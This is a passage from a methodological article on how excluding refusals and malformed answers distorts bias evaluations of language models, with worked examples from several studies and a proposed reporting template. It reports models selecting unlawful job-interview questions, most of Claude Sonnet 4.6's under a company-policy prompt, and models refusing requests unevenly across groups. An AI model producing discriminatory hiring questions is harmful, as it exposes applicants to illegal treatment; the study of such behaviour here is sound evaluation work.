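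Part of the 3.56 also reflects ordinary variation rather than political bias, because any two long completions differ somewhat. The same model scored 2.85 on control pairs, which involve fictional countries or real ones without a recent conflict. With all pairs included, the model's score exceeds the control score by 2.11. Excluding refusals would reduce that difference to about 0.7 if the control score stayed the same.

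For GPT-OSS-120B, exclusion raised the average score from 2.87 to 2.98. This model refused 21.1% of the prompts but usually refused both versions of a scenario, which counts as consistent. Its refusal rates imply that about 23% of its pairs contained a refusal, so those pairs must have averaged about 2.5. Part of the model's apparent even-handedness therefore came from declining to help with either version. Whether that deserves a good score depends on what the score is for. Refusing both versions may reassure a user who wants to know whether the model takes sides, but it doesn't help a user who wants a legal analysis.

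Dropping pairs can't show what the models would have written, so Abboud and colleagues also ran a new experiment in which they told the models to treat all the stated facts as accurate. Both Qwen models and MiniMax-M2.7 then scored lower. When the researchers moved the scenarios to 2023, which the models' training data covers, one-sided rejections became more common and the scores of Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax-M2.7 rose. Across all models and both changes, the shift in score had a correlation of 0.90 with the shift in one-sided rejections.

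These results support a fairly innocent explanation for some of the inequality. A model may know enough about two countries to find one version of a scenario plausible and the other absurd, and then correct the one it finds absurd. Sanctions may have played a similar role in the refusals about North Koreans, but here the researchers varied the suspected cause directly. The explanation is incomplete, because Qwen3.5-122B's one-sided rejections rose from 22.3% to 27.8% of pairs in the 2023 version while its score didn't change significantly. The difference is also still harmful, because someone who asks about one version receives a worse analysis than someone who asks about the other.

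### Filters that remove the result

Filtering out off-format answers can matter as much as filtering out refusals. In *HireWatch*, Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt (2026) asked 18 models to choose 25 job-interview questions from a list of 200, including 50 that US law forbids employers to ask, such as "Are you pregnant?" They measured the share of each model's chosen questions that were unlawful, so the study shows how exclusion shifts a single rate, not a gap between groups.

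Each model completed 700 runs without any reminder of the law. Some prompts gave only the job title, while others added pressure, such as a company policy that required interviewers to assess prohibited topics. The main analysis includes every run and divides by the number of questions the model actually chose. If a completion contains no question numbers, as with a refusal, it scores 0%. As a check, Nghiem and colleagues repeated the calculation with only the runs that listed exactly 25 questions:

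| Model | Runs kept, of 700 | Unlawful share, all runs | Unlawful share, runs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 700 | 0.58% | 0.58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 698 | 21.10% | 21.16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 691 | 1.22% | 0.71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 675 | 2.47% | 0.10% |
| Mistral Large | 659 | 1.20% | 1.20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 636 | 12.56% | 11.82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 349 | 16.32% | 15.79% |

The number of excluded runs says little about the effect. GPT-4o mini lost half of its runs and its rate barely moved. Sonnet 4.6 lost 25 runs and its rate fell by 96%, which took it from the eighth-lowest rate among the 18 models to the second-lowest. The reason is that

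rate for all runs − rate for runs kept = share excluded × (rate for excluded runs − rate for runs kept)

For GPT-4o mini, the excluded half had an unlawful share of about 16.8%, close to the 15.8% in the remaining half. Its lists were never more than two questions too long, and a list of 26 questions differs little from a list of 25. For Sonnet 4.6, almost all violations were in the 25 runs that the filter removed. Those runs must have had an average unlawful share of about 66%, compared with 0.1% in the others.

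Most of those runs came from the prompts with the company policy. There, the decision about what to exclude changes not only the size of the correction for Sonnet 4.6 but also its direction:

| Runs included | Number | Unlawful share |
|---|---|---|
| All, with empty lists scored as 0% | 100 | 14.5% |
| Those that contain a list | 95 | 15.3% |
| Those that list exactly 25 questions | 78 | under 1% |

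The last figure follows from the low average over the 675 runs that the filter kept. Excluding the five runs without a list raises the rate slightly, because those runs had counted as lawful. Also excluding the 17 lists of the wrong length removes nearly all violations from the results, even though, on average, more than four-fifths of the questions on those lists were unlawful.

An employer could still use a list of the wrong length, so the main analysis is right to include it. A researcher who had applied the strict filter from the start, as a routine check on data quality, would have reported that Sonnet 4.6 almost never breaks the law. The problem is visible only in the separate figures for each model, so the overall robustness tests would not have exposed it. The rankings of the 18 models with and without the filter had a correlation of 0.95, and the average change was not statistically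 significant.

These results don't compare groups of applicants, but the equation applies to each group in a bias study. If a filter removed runs like Sonnet 4.6's for one group and runs like GPT-4o mini's for another, it would create or hide a difference between the groups.

### Dropped models and filled gaps

Researchers sometimes exclude whole models that refuse too often. Barmettler left out four models that refused more than 25% of the 67 Swiss policy questions in the analysis. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 83.6%, QVQ-72B 53.7%, o1-preview 32.8% and Gemini 3 Flash 25.4%. Gemini 3 Flash refused 17 questions and would have stayed in the study if it had answered one more. Barmettler also removed a model that had returned only 8 answers and a duplicate entry. Together, these exclusions reduced the total from 72 to 66.

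Some cut-off of this kind is necessary here. Without it, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have been placed near the middle largely because Barmettler's method fills in missing answers with a midpoint value. But with the cut-off, the finding that all the models sit close together, to the left of the centre of parliament, applies only to models that answer most political questions.

Barmettler also filled the gaps with 0, 25, 75 and 100 in place of 50, which rules out the midpoint as the source of this result. But this is a weaker test than it seems, because filling every gap with the same number pushes a model left on some questions and right on others, so the errors partly cancel. For example, a "yes" is left-wing on a minimum wage but right-wing on a larger army budget. A stricter test would fill each gap with whichever answer brings the model closest to the centre of parliament. The conclusion would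 probably still hold, since the remaining models answered at least three-quarters of the questions and their left–right distance from the centre was 3.64 times the standard deviation among them.

The second half of the study shows that a high refusal rate may be specific to a particular prompt rather than typical of the model. Barmettler gave nine models the official information on 48 Swiss referenda, in four languages and at three lengths, and asked them to vote yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the votes when given a brief summary in German, 54% when given one in Romansh, and 13% when given the full text in German. The main analysis used the brief German summary, so it had to exclude Gemini, but an analysis of the full text could have included it. Grok 4.20, however, refused more often with the longer German texts, at 22% to 27% of votes compared with under 9% with the summary.

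Excluding refusals could have exaggerated a real difference in Mistral Large's votes. The model voted yes in 17% of the brief German votes and 82% of the brief Romansh votes, a difference of 65 percentage points. But it refused 42% of the Romansh votes, so the 82% is based on only about 28 answers. If every refusal had been a "no", the Romansh figure would be 48%, still 31 points above the German one. If every refusal had been a "yes", the difference would be 73 points. The language of the question clearly changed Mistral's votes, by somewhere between 31 and 73 points.

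Grok's share of yes votes rose from 6% with the summary to 25% with the full text, but it answered only 36 of the 48 full-text votes. Counting the other 12 as "no" gives 19%, so the rise doesn't depend on excluding them. The rise is still weak evidence about the effect of the text because there were so few yes votes in either version.

Excluding refusals can also make a model seem more consistent across languages. Barmettler counts a model as consistent on a referendum if all its answers in the four languages agree, ignoring refusals. Mistral was consistent on 50% of the referenda, but on the roughly 20 that it refused in Romansh, at most three answers had to agree instead of four.

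### Changes of sign, size or neither

The table groups the main comparisons by how exclusion affected them. For the age and registration gaps, it uses the voters' true race, so it shows the effect of selection without the effect of wrong labels.

| Comparison | Non-answers excluded | Non-answers included | Effect of exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on race, Haiku minus pyethnicity | +10.8 points | −33.4 points | Sign |
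| HurtLex ratio, neighbour set | 0.79 | 1.18 | Sign, by accident |
| Mistral judge's ratio, neighbour set | 4.96 | 3.78 | Size |
| Inconsistency score, Qwen3.5-122B | 3.56 | 4.96 | Size |
| Unlawful questions, Sonnet 4.6 | 0.10% | 2.47% | Size |
| White–Black age gap | 8.7 years | 4.3 years | Size |
| Mistral Large, Romansh minus German yes votes | 65 points | 31 points, if refusals mean "no" | Size |
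| White–Black gap in Democratic registration | 48.7 points | 52.9 points | Little |
| Unlawful questions, GPT-4o mini | 15.8% | 16.3% | Little |
| Inconsistency score, Mistral-Small-3.2 | 3.78 | 3.78 | None |

The most common change was in the size of the result. The inconsistency score and the share of unlawful questions could not have changed sign, because neither can be negative. The only reversal in a measure of bias came from a faulty word list. The reversal in the comparison of classifiers is real, but the size of the second figure depends on counting every unlabelled voter as an error. The two tools were almost equally accurate on the voters they both labelled.

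Mistral-Small-3.2 is the only case where researchers could have known beforehand that excluding refusals would change nothing, because the model never fully refused. GPT-4o mini's result was just as stable with half its runs excluded, but researchers had to score those runs to find that out. In the voter data, the same missing labels doubled the age gap but shifted the registration gap by only 8%, so checking one outcome doesn't show that the same exclusions are harmless for another.

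## Reporting what was excluded

Readers can repeat calculations like these only if researchers publish their counts. Kashif and colleagues cite three papers as examples of removing refusals before scoring. Leidinger and Rogers (2024), in *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?*, had seven models complete search-style prompts such as "Why are older women". Nakanishi, Sano and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Safety of Japanese Large Language Models in Stereotype-Triggering Prompts*, gave three models similar prompts in Japanese. Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed (2026), in *Harm Laundering in GPT Models*, compared how OpenAI models from GPT-2 to GPT-5 continued phrases such as "Women can" and "Men can". All three papers disclose a good deal:

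| Study | Removed before scoring | Share removed | By group? | Rescored with refusals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leidinger and Rogers | Completions that open with a listed refusal phrase | 0% to 98.7%, depending on the model and prompt | Charted by category, such as religion | Not in the main results |
| Nakanishi and colleagues | Refusals found by listed phrases; text that was uninformative or not in Japanese | Refusals: 0.3%, 12.2% and 29.3% by model; other text: 0.8% overall | Charted by category, and by age, gender and region | No |
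| Wyer and colleagues | Refusals | GPT-5 without a system prompt: 11.52% for women, 0.59% for men | Yes | Yes |

### What the disclosed counts reveal

Leidinger and Rogers tested models that are now old, but their paper shows why a report should give the number of answers behind each score. They left refusals out of their scores "so as to not skew the scores". Their regard score measures how favourably a text portrays a group. When they added a safety instruction to the prompt, Llama 2's regard score rose from 29.4 to 81.2, but its refusal rate also rose, from 71.6% to 98.7%. The published percentages are consistent with 2,088 prompts in each setting, so the first score is based on 593 completions and the second on only 27. Leidinger and Rogers omitted scores from their charts when more than 90% of completions were refusals, but their table still includes the score of 81.2.

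They also used a language model as a second refusal detector, and it classed only 51% of the completions in the second setting as refusals. Filtering with it would have left about 1,000 completions instead of 27. Across the study, the two detectors agreed on 77% of completions, with a kappa of 0.44.

In the Japanese study, excluding refusals may account for part of the difference in toxicity between models. Nakanishi and colleagues conclude that LLM-jp, a Japanese model, writes more toxic text than Gemma or Qwen. Gemma and Qwen refused most often when the prompt asked why a group was "so…" or asked for something negative about it, and these prompts also drew the most toxic answers. Removing the refusals therefore left Gemma and Qwen with a milder set of prompts than LLM-jp, which almost never refused.

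The researchers calculated the correlation between models' scores using only the 2,467 of 3,612 prompts that all three models had answered. They could also have compared average toxicity on those prompts, so that differences in which prompts each model answered would not affect the result. They published their code, data and refusal phrases, so others can still make this comparison. They also read 300 completions, 100 per model, and found that all were correctly sorted.

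Of the three, only Wyer and colleagues recalculated their scores without refusals. GPT-5 refused 1,152 of 10,000 prompts about women and 59 of 10,000 about men. Excluding these refusals changed the average scores for women by at most 0.008 on the measures they list, and those for men by almost nothing. However, the paper is inconsistent about whether its main scores include refusals. According to a footnote, the refused rows were excluded, but according to the limitations section, the reported figures cover all rows.

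They also argue that the refusals removed the most harmful completions, so that their GPT-5 results for women are lower bounds. The recalculation can't test this assumption, because GPT-5 never wrote those completions. They write that GPT-5 anticipated discriminatory content about women at 33 times the rate for men, but 33 is the ratio of refusals that came with an explanation (967 for women and 29 for men), and many of those explanations don't mention gender discrimination. The refusal rate for women was about 20 times the rate for men.

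### Keeping refusal as an outcome

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by giving refusals their own category, as Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) did in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*. Before the 2026 Swedish election, they asked six models to write essays, speeches and other texts about 107 policy propositions. Gemini 2.5 Flash then sorted each text into one of five positions, from "only pro" to "only con", or into a sixth category for refusals. It classed 1,301 of 146,350 texts (0.9%) as refusals, and the rate ranged from 0.1% for Mistral to 2.9% for DeepSeek.

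Bruinsma and colleagues count refusals in the denominator when they calculate how often a model supports a proposition. They leave refusals out of the model's average position, which runs from −2 (against) to +2 (in favour), because a refusal has no position. The paper gives enough detail to test whether this exclusion matters in one case, Grok's texts on whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender. Grok wrote 74 texts with an average position of −0.46 and refused three times. If all three refusals had been "only pro" texts, the average would be −0.36, and if all had been "only con", it would be −0.52. The other five models averaged +0.83, so the refusals can't explain why Grok differs.

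The 0.9% doesn't include completions with no text, which were more common. There were 1,952 of these, and 1,720 came from DeepSeek, nearly all because it had reached the length limit. The collection software had recorded them as successes, and the researchers discovered them only in a later audit. DeepSeek's refusal rate was 2.9%, but refusals and blanks together made up almost 10% of its requests. The refusal counts are provisional because the planned check of the classifier by two human coders was unfinished.

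If there are enough refusals, researchers can also analyse what causes them. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) uses a regression to estimate how the chance of a refusal depends on the social group in the prompt, the wording and the persona assigned to the model. The social group affected the chance of a refusal in all four models, and assigning a persona generally made Qwen and Ernie refuse less.

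### Developers' political tests

OpenAI and Anthropic both measure refusals when they test their models for political bias, but report them differently. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, each written from five political perspectives. A model grades each reply from 0 to 1, based on five kinds of bias. One is "political refusals", which covers only refusals with no valid justification under OpenAI's published rules for its models.

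OpenAI describes such refusals as rare but gives no rate in the text. If a model declined angry conservative prompts for a valid reason but answered equally angry liberal ones, the unequal treatment would not count under this heading, because the definition covers only refusals without a valid reason.

Anthropic reports refusals separately. For Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), researchers sent six models 1,350 pairs of prompts that took opposing sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies:

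| Model | Even-handedness | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 3% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | near zero |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 9% |

The post doesn't split the refusals by political side. Opus 4.1's 5% refusal rate could mean that it declined 10% of requests from one side and none from the other, but its even-handedness score makes this unlikely. Suppose the score is the share of pairs judged even-handed, and the grader marks a pair as uneven whenever the model declines only one side. Then at most 5% of pairs can contain a one-sided refusal, so the two sides' refusal rates can differ by at most 5 points. Under the same assumptions, Llama 4's refusals could still all be on one side, with rates of 18% and zero.

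Anthropic published the prompts and grading instructions, so anyone can rerun the test and count refusals for each political side. It also compared graders, and the models' refusal scores from Sonnet 4.5 had a correlation of 0.91 with those from Opus 4.1 and 0.82 with those from GPT-5. Anthropic still reports tests of political even-handedness in its 2026 system cards, and the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again gives one overall refusal rate.

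A separate test treats some refusals as correct. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* describes 300 harmful requests about elections, which the model should decline, and 300 legitimate ones, which it should answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 99.8% of the time, or to all but one of the 600 requests. The combined score doesn't show whether the one error was an unnecessary refusal or an answer to a harmful request.

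### A minimum report

A bias study that excludes non-answers should publish at least the following:

- The exclusion rule and when the researchers fixed it. They may have a good reason to change it later, as Kashif and colleagues did after finding curly apostrophes, but they should then give the results under both versions.
- The number of requests, retries and non-answers of each kind, for every group and every model.
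- The precision and recall of the sorting method in each group, from a sample checked by hand.
- The results among answers and over all requests, which Kashif and colleagues' proposal for two reported results already makes possible.
- Worst-case bounds or a tipping point.
- The raw completions, including the refusals, with any code the provider returned.

Retries need their own count because a retry may go to a different model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article about independent tests of that model, reports that when Anthropic's safeguards flagged a request in the coding tool Claude Code, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and only a separate log recorded the switch. Through the API, a flagged request ended in a refusal unless the evaluator had chosen to resend it to Opus 4.8. A bias study that used this fallback without reporting it could end up comparing one model's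 answers about one group with another model's answers about a second group.

Researchers sometimes have good reasons to withhold completions. Wyer and colleagues withheld completions because the text was harmful, and offer the scores to verified researchers instead. But most refusals contain nothing harmful, so researchers can usually publish them in full, along with a label for every completion they withhold.

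The table below is an example report for the employer test described earlier. Its counts of retries, partial refusals, checked completions and each kind of non-answer are invented.

| | Group A | Group B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Resent after a server error, all successfully | 4 | 6 | |
| Refusals | 20 | 260 | |
| Off-format answers | 25 | 30 | |
| Blank or cut off | 5 | 10 | |
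| Valid answers | 950 | 700 | |
| Of these, partial refusals | 10 | 25 | |
| Favourable answers | 570 | 434 | |
| Rate among answers (95% interval) | 60.0% | 62.0% | −2.0 points (−6.8 to 2.8) |
| Rate over all requests (95% interval) | 57.0% | 43.4% | +13.6 points (9.3 to 17.9) |
| Rate in the 700 pairs with both answers | 66.9% | 62.0% | +4.9 points |
| Worst-case bounds | 57.0% to 62.0% | 43.4% to 73.4% | −16.4 to +18.6 points |
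| Non-answers confirmed by hand | 50 of 50 | 300 of 300 | |
| Non-answers found in 300 completions sorted as valid | 0 | 0 | |

Two notes would complete the report. The first is the exclusion rule: "We excluded any completion without a yes or no, and fixed this rule before collecting data." The second is the tipping point. Assuming 60% of A's missing answers would have been favourable, B would match A if 55.3% of B's missing answers would have been favourable. A study of several models needs one such table per model, and these can go in an appendix.

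### What surveys and clinical trials already require

Survey and medical researchers have had standards for reporting missing people since the 1990s. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) publishes definitions under which every person or household in a sample receives a final code, such as complete interview, partial interview, refusal or non-contact. It also defines several response rates, and researchers should state which one they used. The strictest is

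complete interviews / (complete and partial interviews + refusals + non-contacts + other non-interviews + cases of unknown eligibility)

A second version adds partial interviews to the numerator, and the same choice arises with partial refusals. In the specimen, group B's answer rate is 70% if partial refusals count as answers and 67.5% if they don't. Researchers should state which figure they use.

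The hardest part of the survey formula is accounting for addresses that never reply, because the researcher may not know whether anybody eligible lives there. Researchers who test a model don't have this problem, since they wrote every request and know the denominator exactly. When they retry a request, they should report the first outcome as well as the final one, even though a survey codes each household only by its final outcome, however many times the interviewer called.

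Clinical trials follow the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials (CONSORT), which include a flow diagram. For each treatment group, it shows how many people the researchers assigned, how many received the treatment, how many dropped out and why, and how many the analysis includes. A similar diagram for the employer test would show 1,000 requests sent for group B, 300 not scored (260 refusals, 30 off-format answers and 10 blanks), and 700 analysed. It would also show only 50 not scored for group A, so readers would notice the imbalance.

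The diagram is useful because random assignment makes the groups comparable only at the start, and they may no longer be comparable after people drop out. Trial researchers therefore often analyse everyone in the group to which they were assigned, which is called intention to treat. Paired applications start out even more alike than randomly assigned patients, but excluding answers can also make the groups less comparable. The closest equivalent to intention to treat is the rate over all requests. This is often easier to calculate for a model than for a trial, because the health of a patient who leaves is unknown, while a refused request may simply mean that the applicant got no interview.

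### Judging a paper that discloses little

Many papers report only an overall exclusion rate, or none. If the rate is missing, a reader can often calculate it by multiplying the numbers of groups, prompts and repeats, then comparing the product with the sample size in the results. If a design implies 2,000 requests and the results cover 1,640, the researchers excluded 18%.

An overall rate is enough for a rough check if both groups received the same number of requests. The worst-case width of the gap is then twice the overall rate, however the exclusions are divided. The table applies this to a study that reports favourable rates of 52.5% and 47.5% among answers, a gap of 5 points:

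| Excluded overall | Worst-case width | Possible gap if the model had always answered | Reported gaps certain to keep their direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 points | about 4 to 6 points | Above 2 points |
| 10% | 20 points | −5.5 to 14.5 points | Above 20 points |
| 50% | 100 points | −47.5 to 52.5 points | None |

If 1% of responses are excluded, a reader can accept both the direction and the approximate size of a 5-point gap, apart from sampling error. At 10%, the direction is no longer certain. Establishing it would take a gap of 20 points, which is larger than most published gaps in hiring tests. At 50%, a reader can conclude nothing from the remaining answers alone about how the model would have judged everyone. In Leidinger and Rogers' study, the rate for Llama 2 was above 50%.

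These limits apply only to claims about how a model would have judged the cases it declined. A study that excludes 50% of answers can still show that a model refuses more often for one group, or that one group receives fewer favourable answers in total, if it reports the counts for each group.

A result that fails the worst-case check may still be convincing. Wyer and colleagues found that GPT-5 named breast cancer in 701 of 10,000 completions about men and in none of the 10,000 about women. It refused 1,152 times for women and 59 times for men, so the worst-case width is 12.1 points, which is more than the gap of 7.0. But to close the gap, at least 701 of the 1,152 refused completions about women, or 61%, would have had to name breast cancer, when none of the other 8,848 did. That is hard to believe, so refusals almost certainly don't explain the gap.

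### When non-answers are rare

Many current models hardly ever refuse, and studies of them can report non-answers briefly. If a model leaves two in every thousand requests unanswered in each group, the missing answers could barely change a 5-point gap, so researchers can skip the bounds and give the counts in one sentence. They still have to include that sentence, because readers of a paper that doesn't mention non-answers can't tell whether there were none or thousands.

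The overall exclusion rate can also be low when the rate in a small group is high, as in Sharma and colleagues' study. The check in the table would not detect this because it assumes groups of equal size. If a group makes up 10% of the requests, an overall exclusion rate of 1% could mean that 10% of that group's answers were excluded.

Rare exclusions matter most when the outcome is also rare. Suppose a model writes something insulting in 0.6% of its answers about one group and 0.2% of its answers about another, a gap of 0.4 percentage points. Excluding 1% of completions gives a worst-case width of 2 points for the gap, five times the gap itself. In Nghiem and colleagues' study, a filter removed few of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs but nearly all of the model's unlawful questions.
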